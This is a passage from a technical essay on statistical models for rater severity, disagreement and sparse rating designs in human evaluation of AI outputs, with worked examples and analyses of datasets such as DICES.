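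### The replies

Linacre (2003), in *The Hierarchical Rater Model from a Rasch Perspective*, argues that the right model depends on the raters' job. Another rater adds information, just as another test question does, if the raters are independent experts, but adds nothing if they are scoring machines that should all report the same grade. He accepts that real raters are somewhere in between, because examiners tell them both to use their expertise and to conform.

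This is a good reason to count every expert's opinion about the answers they read. But the lower limit in the table comes from the number of answers. A hundred independent experts who read the same ten answers still can't tell us how the AI model would handle an eleventh prompt.

Analysts can check which kind of rater they have by comparing the raters' rate of exact agreement with the rate expected under the Rasch model. In an example from Winsteps' *Inter-rater and intra-rater Reliability*, raters agree 29.5% of the time, against an expected 21.6%. According to the manual, slightly high agreement is normal for trained raters, and users should consider leaving raters out of the measurement model only when agreement exceeds 90%. This advice seems too relaxed. The example covers 60,480 comparisons, so the excess agreement is unlikely to be chance, and we would see such an excess if raters were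 responding to the same peculiarities of each piece of work.

Another option is to keep the simpler model and correct its standard errors. Song and colleagues describe a correction by Bock, Brennan and Muraki that reduces the weight of each grade by a factor equal to the error variance calculated under independence divided by the correct error variance. In the table's example with six raters, the factor is 0.033 / 0.117 = 0.29, so six grades count as about 1.7 independent ones. The published formula only suits designs in which each question has its own raters, and other designs need their own formulas. Adding up an answer's grades before fitting the model is easier, but Song and colleagues point out that this still understates the errors. The summed scale has more categories than the original, so it appears to carry more information.

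We can also fix the standard errors without assuming true categories. *The Hierarchical Rater Thresholds Model for Multiple Raters and Multiple Items* (Molenaar, Uluman and colleagues, 2021) replaces the ideal category with a continuous value for each answer. This value depends partly on the pupil's ability and partly on the particular answer, and each rater divides the range of values into grades with their own cut-points. Grades given to the same answer are then related, as they should be, but none is treated as the correct one. So the argument about precision is a reason to separate the answer from the pupil's ability, but not to believe in true categories.

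### Signal detection

Linacre also criticises the bell-shaped formula for ignoring grades beyond the ends of the scale, and so making lenient raters look even more lenient and severe raters even more severe. Suppose a lenient rater with φ = 1 and ψ = 1 grades an output whose ideal category is 5. The bell curve centres on 6, which isn't a possible grade. The formula discards everything above 5 and rescales the rest, which gives a 5 with probability 81%. Counting everything above 5 as a 5 would raise that to 94%. Judging from these outputs alone, a rater who really gave 94% of them a 5 would need a φ of about 2.3 under the original formula, instead of 1.

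DeCarlo (2010), in *Studies of a Latent Class Signal Detection Model for Constructed Response Scoring*, uses a different lower level, based on signal detection theory, and applies it to several tests from ETS, an American testing organisation. As in the cumulative model, raters compare a noisy impression with their cut-points, but here the impression is of the ideal category ξ instead of θ. In the version that Molenaar and colleagues give,

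P(rating ≥ k) = logistic(a_r(ξ − c_rk))

The top grade includes every impression above the last cut-point, so nothing falls off the end of the scale.

It can also describe a rater who favours the middle of the scale, which a single bias φ can't do. Suppose a rater has a discrimination of 3 and cut-points at 0.5, 2, 4 and 5.5. For a true 5, the probability of at least a 4 is logistic(3), or 95%, and the probability of a 5 is logistic(−1.5), or 18%. The rater therefore gives a 4 to 77% of true 5s and, by symmetry, a 2 to 77% of true 1s. In the original model, this rater would need a bias of about −1 at the top of the scale and +1 at the bottom. Patz and colleagues suggest letting the bias vary with the ideal category, which adds parameters.

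The formula still assumes that raters can tell any two neighbouring categories apart equally well. That is doubtful for many rubrics, since it may be easy to distinguish a false answer from a partly true one but hard to distinguish "good" from "excellent". DeCarlo and Zhou (2020), in *A Latent Class Signal Detection Model for Rater Scoring*, drop this assumption. How accurately the parameters can be estimated depends on how the grading is divided among raters. In *Studies of Extensions of HRM-SDT for Constructed Responses*, Zhou simulated grades from the equal-spacing version and found that parameter recovery was excellent when every rater graded everything, but only reasonably good when each graded a planned share.

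### Crowds and spammers

Computer scientists developed similar models while trying to get reliable labels from many cheap and sometimes careless workers. They started from a 1979 method that Dawid and Skene developed to infer patients' true responses from medical records. The method gives each rater a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often the rater reports each category for each true category. With five categories, that takes 20 free parameters per rater, compared with two in the hierarchical model. The method assumes no latent quality behind the categories and ignores their order.

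The method starts with a guess at the true categories, perhaps the most common grade for each output. It uses these to estimate each rater's confusion matrix, uses the matrices to recalculate the probability of each true category, and repeats the two steps until the results stop changing. Suppose rater A gives a 4 to 60% of true 4s and 50% of true 5s, while rater B gives a 5 to 10% of true 4s and 70% of true 5s. A gives an output a 4 and B gives it a 5. If the output must be a true 4 or a true 5, and both are equally common, the weights are 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for a true 4 and 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 for a true 5. The output is therefore a true 5 with probability 85%, although its average grade is 4.5.

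A spammer, who grades without looking, has a confusion matrix whose rows are all the same. Such grades don't change the probabilities of the true category, so the method discounts them if it has enough data to estimate the matrix.

Later models used the order of the categories. Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2013), in *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data*, note that an earlier model by Raykar and Yu allowed for ordinal grades but assumed that the truth had only two values. Their own model gives each output a true position on the rating scale. Each rater perceives this position with some error and rounds it to the nearest grade, but also has their own probability of giving a spam grade unrelated to the output. The model can also allow for some outputs being harder to grade than others.

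They tested it on Mechanical Turk workers' ratings of how relevant web pages were to search queries. The Yandex data had 40,340 ratings on a five-point scale, and the TREC data had 91,783 on a three-point scale. The table shows how closely each method's estimates matched reference grades, which came from in-house experts for the Yandex data.

| Method | Yandex: squared error | Yandex: correlation | TREC: squared error | TREC: correlation |
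|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common grade | 0.866 | 0.604 | 0.854 | 0.318 |
| Plain average | 0.699 | 0.664 | 0.649 | 0.359 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.706 | 0.663 | 0.698 | 0.423 |
| New model, equal difficulty | 0.653 | 0.667 | 0.675 | 0.318 |
| New model, varying difficulty | 0.654 | 0.667 | 0.606 | 0.413 |

The plain average does surprisingly well on the Yandex data. Lakshminarayanan and Teh write that their model beats it on every measure, but the equal-difficulty version does worse than the average on the TREC data. Dawid–Skene has the highest correlation there, even though it ignores the order of the grades.

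The new model did much better when up to nine fake ratings per page were added to the Yandex data. Averages, medians and majority votes became much less accurate, while the methods that estimate each rater's reliability held up. This was an easy test for the new model because the fake ratings were uniformly random, as its spam component assumes, whereas real spammers may give everything a 4. The test was also extreme, with up to nine fake ratings and fewer than four real ones per page.

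Lakshminarayanan and Teh's model has no term for rater severity. They considered learning separate cut-points for each rater but decided against it because the estimated truth might then not be on the same scale as the grades. The model therefore suits a crowd with many careless workers better than a panel of careful specialists who differ in leniency.

### Which outputs have a true category?

None of these experiments used AI outputs. Whether the models suit AI outputs depends on the rubric. Patz and colleagues accept that some performances lie on a continuum and others fall into distinct kinds. A true category is most plausible when a rater with enough time could look up the answer. If raters are judging whether a legal citation exists, or counting how many of five required facts an answer includes, a rater who disagrees with the record is wrong. It then makes sense to estimate raters'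 error rates and give careless raters less weight.

Fluency and helpfulness fit the assumption of a true category less well, since nobody can look up whether an answer is a 3 or a 4 for helpfulness. In other cases the rubric is incomplete. The psychiatrists who disagreed about how clearly a chatbot had marked its limits might have agreed if the rubric had specified whether an explicit reminder was necessary. One category would then be correct, but only because whoever wrote the rubric had chosen between two defensible standards.

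The assumption of a true category is hardest to defend for offensiveness. Suppose a model assumes that each rater correctly identifies offensive and inoffensive outputs 70% of the time, and seven out of ten raters call an output offensive. Starting from even odds, the odds that it is truly offensive are (0.7 / 0.3)^(7 − 3), or about 30 to 1. If 70 out of 100 raters call it offensive, the odds are more than 500 trillion to 1. That would be reasonable if every output were either offensive or not, and raters made independent mistakes about which. But if people differ in what offends them, the larger sample is good evidence that about 30% of them are not offended by the output, while the model implies that those people are almost certainly wrong.

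## Rater differences as viewpoints

If people differ in what they find harmful, correcting for leniency can erase real disagreement. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, describe a conversation in which a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when the user returns. Of 104 American raters, 61 called this unsafe and 35 called it safe. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were so few raters. Homan and colleagues attribute the gap to generations of racist violence that have made Black Americans sensitive to lynching, which is a plausible explanation and has nothing to do with leniency.

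Suppose two raters read the same chatbot conversations, and one calls 60% of them unsafe while the other calls 20% unsafe. A model with one severity per rater attributes the gap to the raters and estimates what a typical rater would say. That is an improvement if the first rater misread the question. But if the first rater recognised harms that the second missed, the model has removed a disagreement about how safe the chatbot is, which is what the developer wanted to find out. This affects consistent raters most, because the model absorbs all of a rater's view into severity if they see more harm everywhere, whereas objections to a few conversations that nobody else minds at least show up as poor fit.

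### Prescribing a standard or describing opinions

How much this matters depends on what the developer asked the raters to do. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2022), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two kinds of task. In a *prescriptive* task, raters apply one belief from the guidelines, so that a model trained on their ratings will apply it to new data. In a *descriptive* task, raters give their own opinions, and the ratings serve as a survey of what people believe. Röttger and colleagues urge dataset creators to choose one of the two and document the choice.

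In a prescriptive task, a rater who reports more harm than the guidelines warrant has made a mistake, and adjusting for it is reasonable. The adjustment should compare the rater with the people who wrote the guidelines, since the average rater may also have misread them. In a descriptive task, a sincere opinion cannot be an error, though a rater can still click the wrong button or misunderstand the question.

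Instructions also influence opinions, so the two are harder to separate in practice. In *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) studied 637 people who rated AI-generated images for harm. They found that the guidelines affected both which images people flagged and the moral reasons people gave.

### Two explanations for the same ratings

A rater may report more harm because they perceive more of it or because they need less of it before choosing a high category. Let θ be an output's harm level, b the extra harm that a rater perceives in every output, and d the amount by which the rater's cut-points are lower than other people's. In a cumulative model,

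P(rating ≥ k) = logistic((θ + b) − (c_k − d)) = logistic(θ − c_k + b + d)

Only the sum of b and d affects the ratings. For an output half a logit below a cut-point, a typical rater has a 38% chance of giving a rating above it. The chance is 62% for a rater who perceives one logit more harm, and the same for a rater whose cut-points are one logit lower. These two raters have the same probabilities for every output and category, so collecting more ratings of the same kind doesn't help tell them apart.

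A difference confined to some topics is easier to interpret. A rater with generally low cut-points should report more harm on every topic. If a rater reports more harm than others only in conversations about race, a general habit of giving high ratings can't explain it. The rater might still have a lower cut-point for race alone, but that would itself express a view about racism. Analysts can look for such patterns with the interaction tests that Rasch users apply to raters and groups of outputs.

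It can also help to have everyone rate a few reference outputs whose harm level is not in dispute. If a rater gives these higher harm ratings than other people do, the rater probably has low cut-points, and the analyst can subtract that difference from the rater's other ratings. Any remaining difference is probably one of perception. This works only if everyone perceives the same level of harm in the reference outputs, because a rater who perceives more harm in everything will also perceive more in the references.

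Researchers can also ask raters for their reasons, as in the interviews with the psychiatrists who had different standards for chatbot responses. Wang and colleagues collected 5,372 optional comments. Some raters found distorted faces scary, or objected that red paint looked like blood, so a high harm rating sometimes reflected a badly made image. But a third of the raters wrote none, while 90 wrote more than 20 each, so the comments explain some raters' judgements far better than others'.

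In the same study, each person rated how harmful an image was to them and how harmful others would find it. People generally reported more harm to others, and the size of the gap varied between demographic groups. If people use the same cut-points for both questions, their cut-points can't explain why they rate one kind of harm higher. Like the topic comparison, though, this comparison can't show whether a rater perceives more harm of both kinds.

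### The DICES conversations

The lynching conversation comes from a dataset designed for studying such disagreements, introduced in *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023). It contains 1,340 conversations from a larger collection in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. One part, DICES-990, has 60 to 70 ratings per conversation from raters in the United States and India, each of whom read only some of the conversations. The other part, DICES-350, has ratings from 123 American raters, who each read all 350 conversations and answered "no", "unsure" or "yes" to 16 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and policy violations.

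Aroyo and colleagues did not assume that differences between raters are bias to be removed, but they did exclude 19 of the 123 raters for poor work, including people who were suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. Homan and colleagues add that raters could also be flagged for disagreeing with others unusually often. A manual inspection followed, but screening for disagreement might still remove the minority views that the dataset was meant to preserve.

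The overall rating also makes small differences between raters look large, because a single "yes" to any of the 16 questions marks the whole conversation as unsafe. If the answers were independent, a rater with a 2% chance of saying "yes" to each question would rate 28% of conversations unsafe, and a rater with a 5% chance would rate 56% unsafe. Real answers are not independent, so the effect is probably smaller.

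Safety experts also labelled the DICES-350 conversations, and their labels differed from the crowd's majority verdict in 34% of them. The experts said unsafe and the crowd said safe in 30% of the conversations, and the reverse happened in only 4%. These experts write guidelines for safety raters, so the comparison is roughly between a prescribed standard and a survey of opinion. Whether the crowd was too lenient depends on which of those the developer wants to use.

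### Two analyses of DICES

Homan and colleagues analysed ratings of all 1,340 conversations by 252 raters. They used a cumulative model with shared cut-points and a shift for each rater and each conversation, then added the raters' race or ethnicity, gender, age and education. The rater shifts are effectively severities. Homan and colleagues examined which groups had higher shifts and interpreted the differences as differences in perceived safety, instead of subtracting the shifts.

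Neither race nor gender had a clear effect alone, but combinations of the two did. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to report a problem, and East Asian women were an estimated 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe. Homan and colleagues describe the effect of age inconsistently. They write in their results that older raters gave fewer "safe" ratings, but in their discussion that younger raters were more likely to answer "unsafe".

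Among conversations that experts had rated for harm, the chance that an Indigenous rater would call a conversation unsafe rose from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones, whereas for White raters it rose by only 11 percentage points. Under the model, the probability that Indigenous raters responded more strongly to harm level was 99%. Uniformly lower cut-points can't produce this pattern, because they shift benign and extreme conversations equally on the latent scale. Either the Indigenous raters perceived a larger difference between the two kinds of conversation or they answered more consistently. Because there were only ten of them, from very different peoples, the result needs follow-up before it can be generalized to a population.

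Model fit gives only limited evidence about whether demographic groups differ. Adding the interactions with race improved WAIC by only 51, from about 94,738. The model already had a shift for each rater, so group terms could hardly improve its predictions for the same people, even if the groups differed. The version without demographics had a much worse WAIC of 112,800, but most of that gap probably arose because the demographic models left out ratings from 44 raters who had not reported their race.

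Niu and colleagues applied a Rasch model to a small part of the same data, using five raters and 100 conversations drawn at random from DICES-350. Their article describes the data inconsistently. The introduction describes a partly simulated dataset in which three senior scientists rate 40 junior ones, and one sentence in the results mentions a nine-point scale, but the abstract, the data description and the rest of the results all concern DICES-350.

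Niu and colleagues conclude that the wide range of severities among the five raters reflects legitimate differences in how people perceive harm. Each rater was fairly consistent, with infit between 0.89 and 1.16, which is evidence against random clicking. But consistent raters with different cut-points would produce the same results, so the conclusion depends on the purpose of DICES, not on the ratings. Carelessness may also explain some of the range. One of the five reported almost no harm, and the paper doesn't mention leaving out the 19 raters whom Aroyo and colleagues had excluded. If the five were drawn at random from all 123 raters, there was a 57% chance of including at least one of the 19.

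Some of the article's other evidence for viewpoints is also weak. After fitting the model, Niu and colleagues found an average correlation of −0.14 between the leftover variation in the six summary answers they analysed. They suggest that raters saw some kinds of harm as opposites. But an average of about −0.2 is normal for six answers, even if they all measure the same thing, because the leftover variation must roughly cancel out across them. One of the six is also the overall rating, which follows automatically from the others.

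The intraclass correlation was 0.615 for political affiliation but only 0.025 for policy violations, so raters agreed moderately well about which conversations were political and hardly at all about which broke the policy. A single severity per rater can't describe this difference between questions. Unclear policy questions could explain it as easily as differences in the raters' values.

### Groups with their own consensus

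Cultural consensus models allow groups of raters to disagree about which outputs are worse. Researchers first developed them to study shared beliefs when no answer key exists. In the version for ordinal ratings, each output has a consensus value, and each rater perceives that value with some error. The error is smaller for knowledgeable raters and for outputs that are easy to judge. Each rater also shifts and stretches a shared set of cut-points.

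With several groups, each has its own consensus values and its own shared cut-points. The model estimates who belongs to which group from the ratings rather than from labels supplied by the analyst, so a group need not match any demographic category.

Suppose half the raters put a crude joke at 2 on the harm scale and a dismissive remark about immigrants at 0, and the other half do the reverse. Each half's ratings average 1, so a Rasch model would find no difference in severity between the halves. It would also place both outputs near 1, where almost no rater puts either of them. A consensus model with two groups can recover where each group places each output.

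The correlations between raters show whether one consensus is enough. If it is, the correlation between two raters' perceptions equals the product of their correlations with the consensus, so raters who correlate with it at 0.8 and 0.7 should correlate with each other at 0.56. One number per rater then reproduces the whole table of correlations. If one consensus isn't enough, there are probably at least two groups of raters.

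Uniform shifts remain ambiguous under these models. If one group rates every output as more harmful by the same amount, the analyst can describe the difference as a second consensus or as the same consensus with lower cut-points. A consensus may also be a shared mistake, such as when half the raters misread the same instruction.

### Measuring raters without a common scale

Mishra and colleagues assume that raters do not share a scale of perceived harm, and they object that models with a common scale treat differences in perception as mere misfit or leftover error. But they also assume that an output's true harm level shifts every rater's perception in the same direction, so their model is more restrictive than one with several consensuses.

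Mishra and colleagues' two metrics measure how well a rater's scores follow a reference that labels each output safe or unsafe. The reference can come from trained raters who follow guidelines or from the rest of the crowd. When it comes from the crowd, they turn the other raters' scores into yes-or-no labels at each point on the scale and average the results.

*Monotonic precision area* (MPA) measures whether higher scores go with a larger share of unsafe outputs. Let p_s be the share of unsafe outputs among those to which the rater gave exactly the score s. On a scale from 0 to 2,

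MPA = [(p_1 − p_0) + (p_2 − p_0) + (p_2 − the larger of p_0 and p_1)] / 2

Longer scales have more terms and a larger divisor, and negative totals count as zero. *Weighted recall area* (WRA) is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe output has a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. It differs from the area under the ROC curve, a common measure, only in giving no credit for ties. Mishra and colleagues take the harmonic mean of MPA and WRA.

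For example, suppose the reference labels 15 outputs safe and 15 unsafe. Rater A gives each of the three scores to ten outputs. From the lowest score to the highest, one, five and nine of the ten are unsafe. The unsafe shares are therefore 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and MPA is (0.4 + 0.8 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.80. For WRA, 9/15 of the safe outputs score below 1 and 5/15 of the unsafe ones score exactly 1, and the product is 0.20. 14/15 of the safe outputs score below 2 and 9/15 of the unsafe ones score 2, and the product is 0.56. WRA is the sum, 0.76. The table adds two more raters of the same outputs.

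| Rater | Safe outputs scored 0, 1, 2 | Unsafe outputs scored 0, 1, 2 | MPA | WRA | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 5, 1 | 1, 5, 9 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| B (one point below A where possible) | 14, 1, 0 | 6, 9, 0 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| C (matches the reference, uses only 0 and 2) | 15, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 15 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

B never reverses A's order but does much worse on both metrics, because B's lower scores create ties between outputs that A scored differently. C makes no mistakes but still does worse than A. Mishra and colleagues' published code lowers a rater's MPA for leaving scores unused.

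Mishra and colleagues want to separate scale use from responses to harm, but both metrics depend on scale use. In their own simulations, WRA fell considerably when simulated raters moved some of their scores downwards, although the order of the outputs hardly changed.

They applied the metrics to harm scores from 0 to 4 for AI-generated images, dividing the crowd into 30 groups by ethnicity, age and gender. They compared each group's most common score for an image with the reference. Latino and East Asian groups had the lowest MPA against the labels of trained raters, but their WRA was similar to everyone else's. This could mean that these groups see finer gradations of harm differently from the guidelines. But uneven use of the five scores could produce the same pattern, as it does for rater C.

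The finding about Black raters is harder to attribute to scale use. Black groups were lowest on both metrics when compared with the rest of the crowd, but not when compared with the trained raters. The scores they gave were the same in both comparisons, and only the reference changed. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the guidelines cover harms to marginalised groups better than the crowd's collective judgement does. In support, Black and Latino raters matched the trained raters' labels most closely on images that expressed bias.

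In the second dataset, people rated 107,620 online comments for toxicity. Groups for whom religion was important had lower MPA than others, and groups aged 18 to 24 had the highest combined scores. Those scores measure agreement with the rest of the crowd, so they don't show that young people are better at recognising toxicity.

Neither metric adjusts ratings or estimates how harmful an output is, and neither can be used to compare two AI models rated by different people. A low value can mean that a rater perceives harm differently, that the rater has misunderstood the scale, or that the reference is unreliable. Mishra and colleagues recommend looking at the outputs to find out which explanation applies, and warn against using the metrics to exclude groups.

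However, they suggest choosing the most responsive raters from each group. This would favour the members who agree most with the guidelines or the crowd, so a developer could recruit a diverse panel and still lose much of its disagreement.

### The case for adjusting anyway

Adjusting ratings for severity is compatible with accepting that raters hold legitimate views. Respecting those views does not justify penalising a model just because the raters most alert to harm happened to rate most of its outputs. The adjustment estimates how the same panel would have rated every model, without implying that any rater was wrong.

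The developer still has to decide who belongs on that panel. For the lynching conversation, a panel with equal numbers of Black and White raters would be expected to give 53% "unsafe" ratings, and a panel that was 80% White would be expected to give 43%. If a response fails when most of the panel finds it unsafe, this one would be expected to fail with the first panel and pass with the second. A statistical model can estimate the result for either panel, but it can't determine which panel to use. The developer can also report the severities alongside the adjusted ratings, as Homan and colleagues in effect do, so that the disagreement stays visible.

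A developer who treats every difference between raters as a viewpoint, and never adjusts the ratings, also counts mistakes as opinions. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet reliably tell sincere differences of belief from rater error, bad task design or poor-quality conversations.

This defence works best when raters differ mainly in severity. If groups rank the outputs differently, no adjustment for severity can produce a single ranking that represents them all, and the developer should report each group's results separately. That requires many raters in every group, but according to Aroyo and colleagues, most annotation projects have only three to five raters per conversation in total.

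## What can be separated when raters see different outputs

When three to five people grade each of several hundred outputs, most pairs of raters have few outputs in common, and some have none. Standardising each rater's scores adjusts for differences between raters, but it assumes that they all saw equally good outputs. Rasch and cumulative models can avoid that assumption if several raters graded the same outputs, but otherwise they need a similar one.

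### Two panels with nothing in common

Suppose one panel grades all of model A's outputs and another grades all of model B's. In the Rasch model, add a constant c to the quality of every output from B and to the severity of every rater on B's panel:

(θ + c) − δ − (ρ + c) − τ_k = θ − δ − ρ − τ_k

The constant cancels, so every grade is as probable as before. In the earlier example on a scale from 0 to 3, a neutral rater's expected grade for an output at θ = 0.5 was 1.88. A rater with a severity of 1 has the same expected grade for an output at θ = 1.5. The cumulative model has the same problem, because we can add c to the quality of B's outputs and to all of the panel's cut-points. Collecting more grades from the same panels doesn't help, and fit statistics can't reveal the problem because every value of c fits equally well.

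Linacre's program, applied to such data in *Judging Plans and Facets* (1997), sorts the students into separate subsets but still prints a position for each of them. Student 1 is at 0.09 logits and student 11, in another subset, is at −0.45. The 0.54 difference between them is meaningless, but student 1's lead of 2.34 over student 2, in the same subset, is a genuine estimate.

Sharing raters does not always separate task difficulty from the ability of those doing the tasks. In another of Linacre's examples, two judges both grade every second person, which links the judges, but four people do only task X and four others do only task Y. The grades are lower on X, but they don't show whether X is harder or the people who did it are weaker. An evaluator who tests A on one set of prompts and B on another has the same problem, even with the same raters throughout.

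### What a prior assumes

A Bayesian or mixed model will still produce an answer for disconnected panels. Suppose each panel has five raters and 200 outputs, and B's grades imply a lead of half a logit. The model assumes that the quality of all the outputs follows one normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the leniency of all the raters follows another with a standard deviation of 0.5.

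The average quality of 200 outputs should then hardly differ between panels, while the average severity of five raters could easily differ. Ignoring the noise in individual grades, the difference in average quality has a variance of 2 × 1/200 = 0.01, and the difference in average severity has a variance of 2 × 0.25/5 = 0.10. The model therefore attributes 0.10/0.11, or 91%, of the gap to the raters. It estimates B's lead at 0.05 logits, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.23. If B really is half a logit better and the panels are equally severe, the estimate is far too low and the interval excludes the true lead.

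If each AI model instead has its own average quality, with no prior pulling the two averages together, the estimated lead becomes 0.5, with an interval from −0.12 to 1.12. Both specifications are ordinary, and we can't tell from the data which is right. The first assumes that the two sets of outputs are alike on average, while the second assumes that the two panels are alike on average but allows for chance differences between them.

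Linacre's remedies for data already collected make the same kind of choice explicitly, by treating either the tasks or the groups of people as equal on average. *Group Anchoring in Rater‐Mediated Assessments with Sparse Designs and Rater Effects* (2026) tests the second remedy with simulations and with 13 raters' grades for 75 high-school musical performances. The remedy's estimates for students correlated with complete-data estimates about as well as estimates from partly connected designs did, especially in larger samples. Its estimates for raters were less stable, and the paper cautions against relying on the method to judge their severity.

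An evaluator who assigned outputs to panels at random has good reason to treat the panels' sets of outputs as alike. That reason is missing if, for example, a panel of doctors in London and a panel of crowd workers in Manila each rated outputs from its own users.

### The cost of a thin link

Now suppose the severe rater S grades all of A's outputs, the lenient rater L grades all of B's, and both also grade a few outputs in common. Suppose too that individual grades have a standard deviation of 0.8 points after we account for quality and severity. The difference between the two raters' grades for one output then has a standard deviation of 0.8 × √2 = 1.13 points. With n common outputs, the standard error of the estimated severity gap is 1.13 / √n, which is 0.36 for 10 outputs and 0.18 for 40.

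This error carries over in full to the comparison between A and B. If A's true advantage is 0.5 points and S and L both grade the same 10 outputs, that advantage is 1.4 standard errors from zero, even if each rater also grades thousands of other outputs. With 40 shared outputs, it is 2.8 standard errors. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 points would take 128 shared outputs.

Correcting for a poorly estimated gap between raters can produce more error than ignoring the gap. If the raters really differ by 0.2 points, ignoring the gap produces an error of 0.2, while correcting it with 10 common outputs produces a typical error of 0.36. Partial pooling reduces this risk by shrinking the correction when few common outputs link the raters.

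### Comparing designs

The table compares five ways of using 20 raters who each grade 40 outputs. For each, it gives the standard error of the severity gap between two raters, with the same residual of 0.8 points. The last column also uses the evaluator's random assignment of outputs and takes the standard deviation of output quality to be 1 point.

| Design | Outputs covered | Standard error from shared outputs only | Standard error using random assignment too |
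|---|---|---|---|
| Fully crossed: everyone grades the same 40 | 40 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Random pairs: two raters per output | 400 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Common set: 10 that everyone grades, 30 each alone | 610 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Chain: 20 shared with each neighbour (two raters five links apart) | about 400 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| No overlap: one rater per output | 800 | cannot be estimated | 0.29 |

When outputs are assigned to raters at random, even the design without overlap does fairly well, because each rater scores a fair sample of the outputs. Overlap mainly protects against errors from non-random assignment.

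Chains are the weakest connected design because errors build up from link to link. In *There's More to Groove than Bass in Electronic Dance Music*, 99 raters formed a ring. Each judged four musical samples, sharing two with the previous rater and two with the next, and the last rater shared two with the first. With one grade per sample and our residual of 0.8, the standard error of the difference between raters on opposite sides of the ring would be about 4 points. Collecting several grades per sample, as the study did, would reduce this somewhat. Because the study also assigned samples largely at random, comparing the two raters' plain averages would give a standard error of only about 0.9.

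By contrast, *Many-Facet Rasch Designs* (DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat, 2023) found that, with two raters for every student, standard errors were slightly higher when each rater shared one student with each of many colleagues than when each shared many students with two colleagues. The designs may have looked so similar because Rasch programs usually calculate a rater's standard error as if the other estimates were exact, which leaves out the error that builds up along a chain of linked raters. When most students had only one rater, the best way to link raters was to have them all score a common set of students, although having two raters score every student was better still.

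Common sets are often small. *Strengthening the Ties That Bind* describes a session of the Test of Spoken English in which all raters scored six benchmark recordings. Six AI outputs with one grade each would give a standard error of 0.46 in our example. Some exams use multiple-choice questions as the link, since their scores don't depend on a rater. AI evaluators could use answers that a program can check, but only if those answers measure the same quality as the ratings, which is unlikely for a quality like tone.

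Raters can also be linked when no output is graded twice. Linacre starts with 1,152 grades, from 12 judges who each scored three essays by 32 students. One reduced plan needs 180 grades, and a minimal plan needs only 96. In the minimal plan, each essay has one judge, but a student's three essays go to three different judges. Those judges are linked through the student, as long as one ability underlies all three essays. An AI model that answers many prompts can link raters in the same way if its answers go to raters at random, but not if the statistical model gives every answer a separate quality with no common average.

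In Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish's data, at least two raters graded each of 371 news summaries, and only one rater graded each of many others. They argue that this overlap was sufficient, partly because different raters had graded summaries of the same article. But they fitted a separate model for each of the 19 sources, and each model had an average of only about 20 summaries with multiple raters to link up to 15 raters. Their severity estimates therefore probably depend a good deal on raters having seen summaries of similar quality. They also tried a single model with a term for each source but could not estimate it, possibly because raising a source's term and lowering the quality of all its summaries by the same amount leaves the predicted grades unchanged.

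### What simulations of sparse designs found

*A Simulation Study of the Effect of Rater Designs on Ability Estimation* (Hombo, Donoghue and Thayer, 2001) compared nested designs, in which separate raters judge separate groups of students, with spiral designs, which rotate raters across the students' work. Nested designs gave biased ability estimates for students whose raters were unusually severe or lenient, while spiral designs were surprisingly robust.

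Stefanie Wind's simulations suggest that sparse data harm the estimates for raters more than those for the people they grade. In Wind and Jones (2018), *The Stabilizing Influences of Linking Set Size and Model–Data Fit*, estimates for examinees and tasks changed little when the linking set shrank, while estimates for raters were more sensitive. This makes sense if several raters grade each examinee, because their errors partly cancel, whereas the estimate for an AI output with one rater contains all of that rater's error.

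Detecting an unusual rater is easier than measuring how unusual the rater is. Stafford, Wolfe and colleagues found in *Detecting Rater Effects under Rating Designs with Varying Levels of Missingness* that missing grades had a negligible effect on detecting severe and central raters. In *The Effects of Incomplete Rating Designs in Combination With Rater Effects*, Wind and Jones (2019) could also detect rater effects in all three incomplete designs they tried, but the sensitivity of each indicator depended on the design.

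In *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model*, Uto (2020) examined how much overlap two sittings of an exam need to be linked. The second sitting's candidates were half a standard deviation weaker on average, but the priors did not reflect this difference. Uto counted the link as adequate when the error was about as low as it would have been with correct priors.

| Candidates | Raters | Raters per performance | Smallest adequate number of common raters plus common tasks |
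|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| 100 | 10 | 2 | about 6 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 4 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 2 | 12 |

In the last row's setting, the average error was 0.53 with one common rater and one common task, compared with 0.39 with ten raters and five tasks. Uto needed one or two more common raters or tasks when some of them changed slightly between sittings. An AI developer comparing this year's ratings with last year's has the same problem, and should keep some raters and prompts from one round to the next.

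Adding links between raters doesn't always make adjusted scores more accurate. Yeates and McCray (2024), in *Investigating the accuracy of adjusting for examiner differences*, simulated clinical exams in which groups of examiners shared no students and were linked only by a few videos that most of them scored. When the schools' examiners were equally strict on average, adjusting the scores barely improved their accuracy or made it worse. When average strictness differed between schools by 20% of the scale, adjustment cut the error by up to 71% and made up to 93% of students' scores more accurate.

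That was a favourable test, because the stricter examiners always had the abler students, so the difference did not show in raw averages. In three real exams, the same method had estimated gaps of 5.7% to 7.1% between examiner groups. The choice of videos also matters. In *Determining the influence of different linking patterns*, adjustments based on two videos correlated at about 0.85 with those based on all four, even though the four included the two.

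### Gaps that depend on the output or the grade

Winsteps describes the Rasch model as robust to missing data because it uses only the grades that exist and doesn't need to fill in the others. This is true if the chance that a grade is missing doesn't depend on what that grade would have been.

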